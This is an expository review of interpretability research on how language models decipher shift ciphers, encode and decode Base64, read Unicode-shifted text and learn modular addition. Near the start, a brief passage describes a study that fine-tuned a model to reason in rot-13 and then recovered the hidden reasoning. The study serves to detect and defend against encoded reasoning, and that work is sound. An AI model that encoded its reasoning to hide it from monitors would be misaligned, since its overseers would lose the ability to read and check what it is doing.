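The result for enciphering suggests that a model may retrieve the word, spell it, and then replace each letter. The last step could be an exact procedure that uses a small table. But Leetspeak is an easy case, since "w4t3r" keeps three of the five letters of "water", and Llama had no correct rot-3 or rot-13 answers to examine. Among the open models, only Qwen could supply examples of enciphering with a shift.

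When a network deciphers a word, the absence of separate letters in the logit lens is poor evidence that it never decoded them. Gross and colleagues chose words that each model's tokenizer stores as a single token, so a model had to output a correct English answer all at once. It could still decode the five letters of "water" separately and combine them before outputting the word. The logit lens would miss those letters if the network represented them in a form unlike the one it uses for output tokens.

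Gemma's handling of Base64 was an exception to the usual order. The logit lens showed the first two characters of the encoded answer without showing the English word, or pieces of it, at any layer. Gemma may have stored the encodings of common words, or computed them in a form the lens doesn't show.

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in rot-13. They found that the English word was easiest to read with the logit lens around layer 58. They trained the model on the original model's English responses converted to rot-13, which may have led the network to keep its English representations and add a conversion near the end.

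This evidence covers very few words and only successful answers, so it can't show what goes wrong when a model fails. It is also correlational. An English word can be readable at layer 24 without the later layers using it, and Gross and colleagues did not remove or replace the word to test whether they do.

### Steering towards a shift

Gross and colleagues did intervene in a coarser way, with steering vectors, which are directions added to a network's activations to push its output towards some style or language. They made one from the difference between activations on rot-13 text and on its English translation. Adding it to Llama 3.1 8B produced some rot-13, but also answers in Swahili, Welsh and Somali. The vectors had little effect on Qwen and Gemma until the strength was so high that the output was mostly random.

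The researchers repeated the experiment with rot-7 and rot-21. If the network had one general shifting operation with an adjustable key, a good vector for rot-7 should have set the key to 7. Instead, a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, answered dictionary and cipher prompts mostly in rot-13 under both vectors, and answered general questions in rot-13, rot-3 and several natural languages. Gross and colleagues conclude that the model falls back on familiar shifts, which is consistent with the signs in GPT-4's accuracy that it memorised rot-13.

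The drift does not rule out a general operation, because the vector may have captured only that the text is enciphered and lost the size of the shift. The labels are another weak point, because GPT-4o assigned them and may itself tend to mislabel unfamiliar shifts as rot-13.

### Attention heads that carry "+1"

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, made a much more detailed study of a shift on numbers. Their prompts contained sums that were all off by one, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by an unfinished sum such as 3+3=. A model that picks up the pattern answers 7 instead of 6. All six models gave the off-by-one answer at least some of the time, and more often with more examples. In the main test, that answer never appeared among the examples, so the models could not have copied it.

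They traced the extra 1 in Gemma 2 9B. Attention in each of its 42 layers is split into 16 heads, which work in parallel. To find the heads that mattered, Ye and colleagues used path patching, a kind of activation patching that follows a change along one route through the network:

1. They ran the network on ordinary sums (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=) and recorded each head's output.
2. They ran it on the off-by-one version of the same prompt.
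3. In the second run, they replaced one head's output with the recorded one and let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the final output.
4. They measured how far the network's preference moved from 7 back to 6.

For the last step, let F be the network's score for 6 minus its score for 7, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The effect of a replacement is

r = (F_patched − F_off-by-one) / (F_off-by-one − F_ordinary)

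The value r is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and −100% if it returns the network fully to ordinary addition. Replacing a single head in layer 39 gave an r of −27%.

Working backwards from the output, Ye and colleagues found 18 attention heads in three groups. Eight are "previous token" heads, which act at the answers in the examples. In 1+1=3, such a head acts at the 3 and reads from the equals sign just before it, where the network has already computed the ordinary answer, 2. The head could therefore detect that the example's answer is one higher.

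Six "function induction" heads act at the final equals sign and read from the example answers. They are named after induction heads, a known copying mechanism. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head raises the probability of "B". The heads in Gemma have a similar arrangement but carry forward a rule instead of a token. The remaining four heads, in the last two layers, seem to adjust the balance between the competing answers. Together they favour the ordinary sum, but Ye and colleagues say their exact role is unclear.

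Ablation supported this account. With 16 examples in the prompt, Gemma gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. Replacing the outputs of the six function induction heads with those from the ordinary prompt made it give the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference. The six function induction heads are therefore needed to add the extra 1, but not for the ordinary addition.

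The researchers tested what the heads contribute by adding their outputs to an unrelated prompt, "2=2" followed by "3=", where the natural answer is 3. They did this for every input digit x. One head raised the score of x + 1, another lowered x − 1, a third raised every digit above x, and a fourth lowered x itself. Only the first head came close to adding 1 by itself, but the combined output of nine heads (the six plus three weaker ones) did add 1 to single digits.

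This result is consistent with both sides of the dispute about "bags of heuristics". The rule "favour any digit above x" only narrows the answer, so it is a heuristic by the definition used here, but several such rules added together can carry out a definite arithmetic operation. Whether the network has a procedure depends on whether one examines the heads separately or their sum, and on whether the sum works for every input.

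The 18 heads are only part of the mechanism. When Ye and colleagues knocked out the parts of the network outside the circuit, F was 0.56, compared with 7.17 for the full network on ordinary sums and −1.26 on off-by-one sums. The circuit thus covered (7.17 − 0.56) / (7.17 + 1.26), or 78.4%, of the gap between the full network's two scores. But a positive F means a preference for 6, so on average the isolated circuit still slightly favoured the wrong answer. Adding six more heads raised the share covered to 89%, which is enough to make F negative. The researchers did not analyse the feed-forward layers, which may be where the network applies the rule that the heads deliver.

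### The same heads on letters and in base 8

For a cipher version, Ye and colleagues gave Gemma 16 single-letter examples such as "c → e" and "x → z", which shift each letter forward two places (rot-2), and asked for the next letter without stating the key. Gemma did reasonably well at shifts of one to three places forward, one or two places back, and 13 places, but poorly at all others. Its performance on the version with several letters was too poor to study.

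Replacing the outputs of the six function induction heads with those from a prompt that leaves letters unchanged reduced accuracy on rot-2 to 36%. Replacing the outputs of the three weaker heads as well reduced it to 0%. The results were similar on a multiple-choice task in which the model had to answer one letter too late (B for A, C for B). Accuracy fell to 12% with six heads replaced and to almost zero with all nine replaced. The three weaker heads seem to matter more for letters than for numbers.

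The same heads therefore help with shifts of both numbers and letters. It is less clear what information they carry in the cipher task. On numbers, their output changed with the size of the shift, and one head specialised in shifts of two. On letters, the evidence comes from ablation. Replacing the heads' output with the output for "leave the letter alone" would lower accuracy whether the heads carry the distance to move or only indicate which stored table of letter pairs to use. The shifts that Gemma could handle are consistent with both, because short distances suggest stepping and 13 suggests a memorised table.

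Addition in base 8 exposed another limit. A column carries at 8 instead of 10, so the units digit is sometimes two higher than in the decimal sum. Someone who has the decimal answer can correct it only if they know when a correction is needed. Ye and colleagues separated three cases and tested 100 prompts of each, with 32 solved examples per prompt.

In a sum such as 60 + 16 = 76, the units column doesn't carry in either decimal or base 8, so the decimal answer is already correct. Gemma left it unchanged 93 times. In 25 + 16, the decimal answer is 41 and the base-8 answer is 43, so only the units digit needs to change. Gemma changed only that digit 14 times and changed nothing 83 times. In 13 + 35, both digits of the decimal answer need to change, from 48 to 50, and Gemma changed both only 16 times. With the function induction heads ablated, Gemma left the decimal answer unchanged in all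 300 prompts.

The heads evidently produce the corrections, but the network often fails to make them when it should. Shift ciphers have a similar condition, since a letter near the end of the alphabet has to wrap around. A general shifting procedure would also work for any key, but Gemma failed on most keys. The heads are best described as a reusable way to pass on a small adjustment the network inferred from examples. A decoder could use this as one component, but it is much less than subtraction modulo 26.

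Success on an unfamiliar task can be misleading, as a small experiment in the same paper shows. Ye and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on a mixture of ordinary sums and sums whose answers were two too high. It did badly on both tasks but got 76% of off-by-one sums right, although it had never trained on any. It appears to have averaged the two tasks. If it had been tested only on off-by-one sums, it would have seemed to have learned a general rule for offsets.

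### The circuit nobody has published

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete circuit for a large language model decoding a cipher with a known key. Such a circuit would have to show how the network recovers the spelling of the ciphertext, reads the key from the prompt, combines the key with each letter, and turns the separate letters into an output token.

The closest recent work concerns abstract patterns. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studied prompts of three-item sequences in which the last item repeats the first or the second. The items are arbitrary, so after "lamp river lamp" the network might have to complete "stone cloud" with "stone". Earlier research had found a three-stage circuit for this task. Some attention heads turn the items into roles such as "first" and "second", others identify which role comes last, and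 "retrieval" heads fetch the item in that role.

Wessel found that the circuit was already present when the network was mostly failing. With one example, Gemma 2 2B completed the "first item again" pattern correctly 17% of the time. When Wessel copied in the circuit's activations from a prompt with ten examples, accuracy rose to 88%. With no examples, it rose from 1% to 56%. A model that fails at rare shifts could likewise already have the circuit it needs, although nobody has shown this for ciphers.

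The circuit also separates choosing a rule from applying it. Wessel averaged the outputs of the circuit's heads over many prompts with ten examples each and injected the result into prompts with no examples, which raised accuracy to 86%. When the retrieval heads were ablated, the same injection gave 13%. A cipher circuit might also have one part that holds the key and another that applies it.

Wessel also tested letter puzzles in which "a b c" becomes "a b d" and the network has to make the same change to "d e f". The answer requires a step from "f" to "g", which is rot-1 on a single letter. The signal in the circuit again grew with more examples. But the method picks out components that distinguish one rule from another, so it could miss a component that supplies the next letter whatever the rule.

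### Breaking a cipher without the key

A general substitution cipher can replace each letter with any letter, as long as no two share a replacement. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, and 25 of them are shift ciphers. Large language models have some ability to infer such substitutions from context. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced some tokens in prompts with unrelated ones and found that models did better when the replacement was reversible. They also report evidence of decoding in the models' internal representations.

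A clearer case is ALICE, a transformer with 85 million parameters that Shen and Smith (2025) built only to solve substitution ciphers. It receives only the ciphertext, with spaces and punctuation left in place, and outputs the whole plaintext in one forward pass. Unlike a chatbot's network, it can read the text in both directions. They trained it on English quotations enciphered with random keys.

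Statistical inference is the right method for this task. In the formula given earlier for an unknown key, P(k) is now the same for all 26! keys, so only the output prior remains:

P(k | c) ∝ P(x_k)

The best possible solver picks the key that produces the most probable English. ALICE needs a preference for likely text to choose between keys, but the same preference made GPT-4 introduce errors into correct decodings when it knew the key.

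Even a perfect solver will fail on short messages, because a text such as QXXK could be BOOK, DOOR or FEET. Identifying one of the 26! possible keys takes about 88 bits of information. A letter could carry 4.7 bits if all letters were equally likely and independent, but English carries only about 1.5 bits per letter, so each letter of ciphertext supplies about 3.2 bits towards identifying the key. It therefore takes about 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters, on average, to determine the key. ALICE's errors follow this limit. It often made five or more mistakes on texts of fewer than 30 characters, but at about 75 characters more than 90% of its solutions had at most one mistake, and from about 150 characters about 95% were perfect.

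Shen and Smith trained ALICE with between 10 and 10,000 different keys, keeping the number of training examples the same, and tested it on random new keys. ALICE generalised reliably with 1,500 training keys but not with 1,000. Networks trained on fewer keys reached a low error on their training data faster, which suggests that they memorised the keys. With 750 or 1,000 keys, accuracy on new ciphers was high at first, then fell, and never fully recovered.

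Shen and Smith emphasise that 1,500 keys are only 3.7 × 10⁻²⁴ of the total, but that fraction makes the network's success look more mysterious than it is. There are 26 × 26 = 676 ways to pair a ciphertext letter with a plaintext letter, and each pair appears about 58 times in 1,500 random keys. A new key therefore combines pairs that already appeared in those 1,500. The network still had to learn how to find the right combination, because a table of 1,500 complete keys would be useless for any other key.

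Some of the decoding method is built into ALICE's design. Before the network chooses its output letters, it averages its representations of every occurrence of the same ciphertext letter, so it always translates that letter the same way. The standard version did not fully learn that two ciphertext letters can't stand for the same plaintext letter, and it sometimes broke this rule. Another version enforces the rule by outputting a complete one-to-one key. On texts of under 128 characters, that version got 1.27% of characters wrong, compared with 1.09% for the standard version. Breaking the rule therefore did very little to reduce the standard version's accuracy on typical text.

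Shen and Smith also examined ALICE layer by layer by applying its final decoding step to the output of each earlier layer, much like a logit lens. The error rate fell through successive layers. They then trained probes to predict the plaintext from each layer, and compared the counts of single letters, pairs and longer strings of up to eight characters in the probes' output with those in the true text. The counts of single letters matched well even in early layers, while those of longer strings matched only later. Shen and Smith interpret this as a progression from letter frequencies to words, similar to the way people solve these puzzles.

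That interpretation is plausible, but the same pattern could arise without two separate stages. As with exact-match accuracy, a long string matches only if every letter is right, so long strings would improve late even if every layer used the same method and made fewer mistakes than the one before. A more direct test would change the network's early guess about one letter, for instance making it read a ciphertext Q as E instead of T, and check whether the words in later layers change to fit.

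## Whether models compute Base64 or recall it in pieces

Base64 has no secret key, but unlike a substitution cipher, which replaces a letter the same way throughout a message, it can encode the same letter differently depending on the letter's neighbours and position in the text. Programmers use Base64 to send images and other data through systems that accept only plain text, such as email, so it is very common online. A language model has therefore had many chances to learn how Base64 works and to memorise fragments of it.

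### From three bytes to four characters

Computers store text as numbers. In ASCII, the standard code for English text, M is 77, a is 97 and n is 110. Each number fills one byte, or eight bits, so "Man" is

01001101 01100001 01101110

Base64 joins the three bytes into a row of 24 bits and cuts the row again every six bits:

010011 010110 000101 101110

In decimal, these groups are 19, 22, 5 and 46. Base64 numbers its characters from 0 to 63 in the order A to Z, a to z, 0 to 9, + and /, so "Man" becomes TWFu. If the number of bytes isn't a multiple of three, the encoder fills the gap in the last group with zeros and usually adds one or two equals signs. Decoding reverses these steps.

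| Output character | Where its six bits come from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T | first six bits of M | 19 |
| W | last two bits of M, first four of a | 22 |
| F | last four bits of a, first two of n | 5 |
| u | last six bits of n | 46 |

Each Base64 output character depends on at most two input bytes, so a network could encode exactly in several ways. It could recover the bits, regroup them into sixes and look up each group in a table of 64 entries. It could also skip the bits and store the outputs for input characters directly. ASCII has 95 printable characters, so the first and last output characters in each group of four would each need a table of 95 entries. The middle two each depend on two input characters, so they would each need 95 × 95 = 9,025 entries. That makes 18,240 entries in total, and the network would also have to track position modulo three to pick the right table. A cruder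 network could store the outputs for all 95³ = 857,375 three-character groups. Any of these would be an exact procedure if every entry were right.

Keeping track of position matters because a word's encoding depends on where it starts. "Man" alone becomes TWFu, but with one space in front it becomes IE1hbg==, and with two it becomes ICBNYW4=. A network that relies on memorised words therefore needs three versions of each.

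Tokenization makes all of this harder because it cuts Base64 into chunks from the tokenizer's vocabulary, which need not line up with the groups of four characters. Suppose a network is decoding, and the tokens so far were 2, 3, 5 and 1 characters long. It has read 11 characters, so the next token begins with the last character of the third group. The network has to keep an accurate count throughout the string. When it encodes, each token it writes may contain several Base64 characters, and it has to work out all of them in one forward pass.

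Tokens can make recall easier. Some tokenizers treat ICAgICAg, which stands for six spaces, as a single token, so a network can memorize its meaning as one entry. But the token has this meaning only if it starts at the beginning of a four-character group. If a group starts at its second character instead, the text decoded from there begins with backspace characters.

### Early evidence and an early argument

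Some of the first evidence of what networks learn about Base64 came from a single-layer transformer that researchers at Anthropic studied in 2023. They used dictionary learning, a method that describes a network's activity as a combination of many features, each active on only a small share of text. A dictionary of 512 features had one that was active on Base64, and a dictionary of 4,096 features had three.

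One of the three features responded mostly to letters in Base64, and a separately trained network had a very similar feature. Another responded to digits. Both made further Base64 more likely, but the digit feature favoured tokens that weren't digits, probably because the tokenizer merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token never follows another. The last feature was active on Base64 that encodes ASCII text, such as the run of spaces above.

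That last feature could recognise encoded text from statistics alone, without decoding it. Printable ASCII codes run from 32 to 126, so the first six bits of such a byte always make a number from 8 to 31. The first character of every group is therefore a capital letter from I to Z or a lowercase letter from a to f. A network can learn this pattern without mapping any group to the text it encodes. The features show that the small network recognised Base64 and could continue it plausibly, but they don't show that it could translate it.

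Hartmann (2024), in *LLMs Understand Base64*, found that chatbots could answer questions such as "What is 2 + 3?" when he typed them in Base64. He suggested that larger networks would learn to translate it because many web pages show a text next to its encoded form. A network that learns to predict one from the other must, he argued, either memorise every instance or learn the rule, which takes much less capacity.

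This leaves out the possibility that a network memorises pieces. Every message that begins with "What is" and a space begins with V2hhdCBpcy in Base64, as both of Hartmann's example questions did. A network could recall that piece, and thousands like it, without a rule that works for arbitrary strings.

### Words and random strings

Random strings can help test whether models compute Base64 or recall it in pieces, because they contain few familiar pieces. *Base64Bench*, a benchmark posted on LessWrong in 2025, includes many of them. It has 50 texts for each of 34 types of data, from common words and web addresses to imitation passwords and encryption keys. Each model had to encode and decode all 1,700 texts without tools or written reasoning, for a total of 3,400 samples.

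Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the samples exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5 got 65.8%. GPT-5's reasoning was set to the minimum because users cannot turn it off. Three other Claude models are missing from the results because they refused the task or set off safety filters too often.

The benchmark also measures how close a wrong answer came by counting the single-character edits between the answer and the target. For encoding, it decodes the model's answer first, and an answer that cannot be decoded scores zero. Counting a 95% match as success raises 3.7 Sonnet's score from 75.9% to 91.6%, so about two thirds of its failures were near misses. A piece-by-piece method with occasional slips would produce this many near misses more readily than recall of whole strings. The near misses also suggest that the model rarely lost track of its position, since dropping one Base64 character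 shifts the bits and garbles everything after it.

All but the smallest models encoded common words and technical text well. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest, encoded some common words but little else. The smaller models mostly failed on random strings, while the larger ones could handle moderate lengths. 3.7 Sonnet encoded random strings of about 130 characters perfectly 42% of the time and decoded them perfectly 58% of the time. The benchmark's author concludes that the small models rely mainly on memorisation and that the large ones use a method that is at least partly algorithmic.

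### What 42% implies

If each character of a 130-character string has the same chance p of coming out right, and the errors are independent, then p¹³⁰ = 0.42 and

p = 0.42^(1/130) ≈ 0.993

3.7 Sonnet's 42% success rate at encoding corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per character of text, and its 58% at decoding corresponds to 99.6%. This small difference may not mean that encoding is harder at each step, because 130 characters of text become 176 characters of Base64, and the encoding accuracy per character written is 99.5%. The gap could also be chance, since it is only 21 successes against 29, with 50 strings in each direction.

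The same 99.3% per-character accuracy accounts for most of the failures on longer strings. At that rate, a model should encode an 800-character string perfectly about 0.5% of the time. 3.7 Sonnet correctly encoded one string of roughly that length, and no model correctly encoded any of the strings of 1,700 or 3,200 characters. A steady error rate would produce these failures, so they don't show that the method breaks down on long inputs. However, 3.7 Sonnet decoded a 1,700-character key perfectly, which has only about a 4% chance of happening at least once in 50 tries if errors are independent. The errors may cluster in some strings.

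The effect of string length also weakens the case that small models only memorise. Suppose a small model used the same method as a large one but got each character right only 90% of the time. It would encode a five-letter word correctly 59% of the time, and more often if it had also memorised common words. It would encode a random string of 130 characters correctly about once in a million tries. The benchmark's words are short and many of its random strings are long, so a small model can fail on those strings because of their length alone. Testing small models on random five-letter strings would show whether memorisation or length explains the difference.

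The inference is stronger for the large models. Getting 42% of whole strings right means getting about 98% of the three-character groups right. If the strings use only letters and digits, there are 62³ (about 238,000) possible groups, and most, like xQ7, appear in no English word. A network that knew only the Base64 for words and common fragments would fail on nearly all such strings.

A memorised table of all 238,000 groups would fit in less than a megabyte, but it would be hard to learn because a network would seldom see any particular group, such as xQ7, next to its encoded form. Every group with a Q followed by a 7, however, helps the network learn a table for pairs of characters. Tables for single characters and pairs are therefore more plausible, and they would give the same answers as regrouping bits. The benchmark's author is justified in calling the large models' method algorithmic,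 in the sense that it reuses small steps on new strings, but the scores don't identify those steps.

Researchers might be able to tell from a model's errors whether it computes Base64 or recalls it in pieces. If a network uses tables for characters and pairs, the second and third characters of each Base64 group should go wrong more often than the first and fourth, because each depends on two letters instead of one. If it recalls whole groups, an error should often spoil several neighbouring letters, and rare groups should fail more often than common ones. The benchmark's author published the logs, so researchers could check both predictions. The author also suggested studying how models handle Base64 internally.

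Newer models decode ordinary messages almost perfectly. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), Claude, GPT and Gemini models recovered 86, 87 and 87 of 87 messages written in literal Base64, respectively. Scores this high leave few errors to study, and the models' prior toward likely output may have corrected some decoding errors.

### A key that came out wrong

The benchmark began by accident, when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was writing a fictional record of a software agent at work. The record included a program that would encode a few lines of data in Base64, followed by its output. No program ran, so Gemini had produced the Base64 itself. The benchmark's author decoded it and found that most of the data was correct, including an identifier with 32 random-looking digits and letters. However, one underscore had become a hyphen, and a long encryption key was badly corrupted.

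*Base64Bench* gives both the original key and Gemini's decoded version. Its author points out that most of the mistakes fall in the key, which is random and unlikely to be in the training data, as one would expect if Gemini relied on memory. But the first 52 characters of the key are a label that is the same in every key of that type, and Gemini did worst there. It went wrong after seven characters and didn't recover until the label ended. It then got 80 of the next 88 characters right, and those hold the random part.

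The label is Base64 for the name of the key's type, and Gemini had to encode it a second time. Part of what it wrote, decoded twice, reads "dradementer:", a nonword that contains common English pieces such as "dem", "ent" and "er". Gemini may have started writing plausible Base64 instead of encoding the label, much as GPT-4 replaced correctly decoded letters with plausible words.

The garbled label was also three characters shorter than the real one, exactly one Base64 group, so the text after it was still split into the same groups. A loss of one or two characters would have changed how Gemini had to encode everything that followed.

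In the random part, the eight wrong characters are all isolated. That counts against recall of whole groups, where a wrong choice would often produce two or three wrong letters in a row. The most revealing error is in the letters LpG. Their correct Base64 is THBH, but Gemini wrote TG9H, which is the correct Base64 for LoG, so two output characters changed together to produce one wrong letter. Gemini may have misread p as o and then encoded the o correctly, which would be a copying error before an otherwise sound procedure. Or it may have recalled TG9 as a familiar piece, since the Base64 of words such as "Look" and "London" begins with it.

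### Reading Byzantine musical notation

Many language models can read English sentences encoded as Byzantine musical symbols, another odd skill that shows how much can depend on the tokenizer. Unicode, which gives a number to every character in the world's scripts, keeps the ASCII numbers for English letters, so a is still 97. Its block of Byzantine musical symbols starts at 118,784, and adding that to each letter's number turns an English sentence into a row of these symbols.

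Erziev (2025) found this in *À la recherche du sens perdu* by testing 14 models on 4,342 similar encodings, though some models saw only part of the set. The test message asked the model to say "abracadabra". Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, understanding 301 encodings without a hint. The first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, understood 177, but only 128 of these were among the 301. If both models had a general method for undoing such encodings, their successes should have overlapped more.

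*Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) treats the encoding as a shift cipher on Unicode numbers, without wrap-around. In its test of many shifts, with six messages for each, the models had to infer the shift themselves and answer immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on small shifts and got worse as the shift grew, as it would if it had learned only the shifts that appear in its training data. But its accuracy was nearly perfect at a shift of 118,784, and it failed when the shift was one or two places larger. A network that subtracts whatever shift it infers would decode 118,785 as accurately as 118,784.

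A possible explanation lies in how tokenizers treat rare characters. Most of these characters have no token of their own, so the tokenizer breaks them into bytes or short runs of bytes. In o200k, a public tokenizer from OpenAI, the symbols that stand for a, b and c become these token numbers:

| Letter | Tokens for the shifted symbol |
|---|---|
| a | 43120, 223, 94 |
| b | 43120, 223, 95 |
| c | 43120, 223, 96 |

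The first two tokens are the same for every lowercase letter, and the third increases in alphabetical order, except for a break at m. A network could ignore the first two and translate the third, which would reduce the enormous shift to a table of 26 entries.

This explanation is unproven. The network receives a vector for each token, not the token's number, which is only a label. The blog post therefore calls the match "only a vague hint". The match would be stronger evidence if the vectors of tokens with neighbouring numbers also formed a regular sequence, but nobody had checked this. Anthropic has also not published Claude's tokenizer.

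Daniel Paleka suggested a variant that relies on byte values instead. The last byte of the symbol for a is 161, which is 64 more than 97, the ASCII code for a, and the same difference holds for the other lowercase letters. If the network has learned the values of its byte tokens, it could treat the first two tokens as a signal to subtract 64 from the third.

This would also help explain why the neighbouring shifts fail. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode as bytes, puts the last six bits of a character's number in its final byte. A shift that is a multiple of 64, such as 118,784, doesn't change those bits, but a shift of 118,785 does. Erziev's 4,342 encodings all preserve the final six bits. When he instead moved the letter's bits towards the front of the code, 3.7 Sonnet understood only 0.9% of the versions he tried.

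The final byte alone can't explain the skill, since models failed on most encodings that preserve it. GPT-4o also kept some ability at a shift of 118,785, which is better explained by regular token numbers than by a fixed subtraction of 64. Erziev had suspected from the start that the tokenizer played a part, but thought tokenisation alone could not account for the skill.

It is also unclear how models learned to handle English written in Byzantine musical symbols, since hardly anyone writes it that way. *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* suggests that the network may reuse circuits from other tasks. One candidate is the circuits that handle scripts whose characters the tokenizer splits. Anthropic's one-layer network from 2023 had one feature for the opening bytes of Tamil characters and another for the byte that completes them. A larger network with similar features would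 already use the opening bytes to identify the script and the last byte to identify the character.

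## Small networks that add modulo a number

Decoding one letter of a shift cipher is subtraction modulo 26, and subtracting the key k gives the same letter as adding 26 − k. Researchers have analyzed few networks as thoroughly as the small ones that do modular addition, so these show what an exact procedure can look like when a network learns it from examples.

In the usual setup, the network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to output their sum modulo a fixed number n. Each number is a separate token, and nothing about the tokens indicates that 5 comes after 4. Researchers train the network on some of the n × n possible pairs and test it on the rest.

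In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The model had four attention heads and a feed-forward layer of 512 neurons. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it answered nearly all the others correctly. The researchers then worked out its method from its weights and activations.

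### Adding numbers by adding angles

The numbers from 0 to n − 1 can be placed evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because a full turn leads back to the start, sums wrap around to 0 after n − 1. With 26 letters, each step is 360/26, or about 13.8 degrees. F is number 5, so it sits at 69.2 degrees. Undoing rot-3 turns it back three steps, or 41.5 degrees, to 27.7 degrees, which is the position of C.

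The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, the coordinates of a point on the circle. To get the coordinates for the sum of two angles, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w = 2πf/n is the angle between consecutive numbers, and f is a whole number called the frequency. The numbers go round the circle f times, so the angle between consecutive numbers is five times as large at frequency 5 as at frequency 1.

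The network still has to turn this angle into one of n possible answers. It gives every candidate c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store, so this step needs only fixed weights and addition. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. The network computes scores at several frequencies, adds them for each candidate, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

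### Exact answers from approximate values

A single frequency would be enough if the network could calculate perfectly. When it decodes F under rot-3 at frequency 1, C scores 1 and its neighbours B and D score 0.971, a lead of only about 0.03. If C's score were 0.015 too low and B's were 0.015 too high, the network would choose B. Modulo 113, the lead would be about 0.0015.

Adding frequencies 5 and 7 makes the lead much larger:

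| Candidate | Steps from C | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Frequency 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B or D | 1 | 0.971 | 0.355 | −0.121 | 1.205 |
| G or Y | 4 | 0.568 | 0.121 | 0.885 | 1.574 |
| P | 13 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

At each frequency, different wrong letters score almost as high as C. At frequency 5, for example, H and X score 0.971 because they are five places from C, and five times five is 25, almost a full turn of 26. But no wrong letter scores well at all three frequencies. When the three scores are added, the next-highest letters are G and Y, about 1.4 below C.

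The cosines can therefore be quite inaccurate. If each one is off by at most 0.23, each total is off by at most 0.69, and C still has the highest total. An exact procedure can use approximate values if the errors are too small to change the answer for any input.

Which frequencies work depends on the modulus. Modulo 26, an even frequency puts letters 13 places apart, such as A and N, at the same point on the circle, so at least one frequency must be odd. This problem does not arise modulo 113, because 113 is prime.

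### Evidence from the weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to find the frequencies in the network's weights. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were prominent in the vectors for the input numbers, and only five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered later in the network. A weighted sum of cosines at these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

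Ablations suggest that the remaining 5% was mostly noise rather than the product of a second mechanism. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's loss, which measures how far the network is from giving all its probability to the right answers. Removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the parts of the feed-forward activity that carried the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

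They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas based on sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change. In each of these neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation. The other 79 neurons kept their original activity, so this test provides little evidence about them.

Later studies found the same kind of solution in other networks. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Aceituno and colleagues fitted a trigonometric function to the scores of networks trained modulo 31. In the two versions they checked this way, the function alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair. Schiffman found rotations in three transformers trained modulo 53, using an automated method that does not assume what form the computation takes. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and trigonometric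 identities in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

Some networks concentrate their waves in fewer frequencies than others. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which used addition modulo 97, five frequencies held 98.5% of the strength of a transformer's input vectors, but about 75% in networks without attention. The comparison used one training run for each type of network.

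### What changes before test accuracy jumps

The network trained to add modulo 113 had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the data. It kept failing on most other pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

To see what was happening in between, Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. Removing them should raise the loss a lot if the network relies on the trigonometric method, but only a little if it has memorised the table, because a memorised table should be spread over many frequencies.

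During the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with training loss, as it would if the network were memorising. From then until about epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test losses stayed flat. The network was moving from memorising answers to computing them. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorised solution.

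Grokking is probably caused by weight decay, which pushes a network towards smaller weights during training. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a related explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one that does the same job with smaller weights.

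Poor test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has no general procedure, because it may have one that is incomplete or masked by memorisation. But the progress measures would have given little advance warning. The review points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. Here, they first had to know which five frequencies the network would eventually use.

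How early the procedure appears depends partly on what counts as having it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined networks that had failed to generalise because many of their training labels were wrong. The trained networks got 0.40% of answers right, but idealised networks built from the positions of their waves got 95.8%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an existing algorithm. However, the researchers cleaned up the waves themselves, and they knew which pattern to look for. The result shows that the weights contained the information needed for the procedure, but the original networks could not use it to answer correctly.

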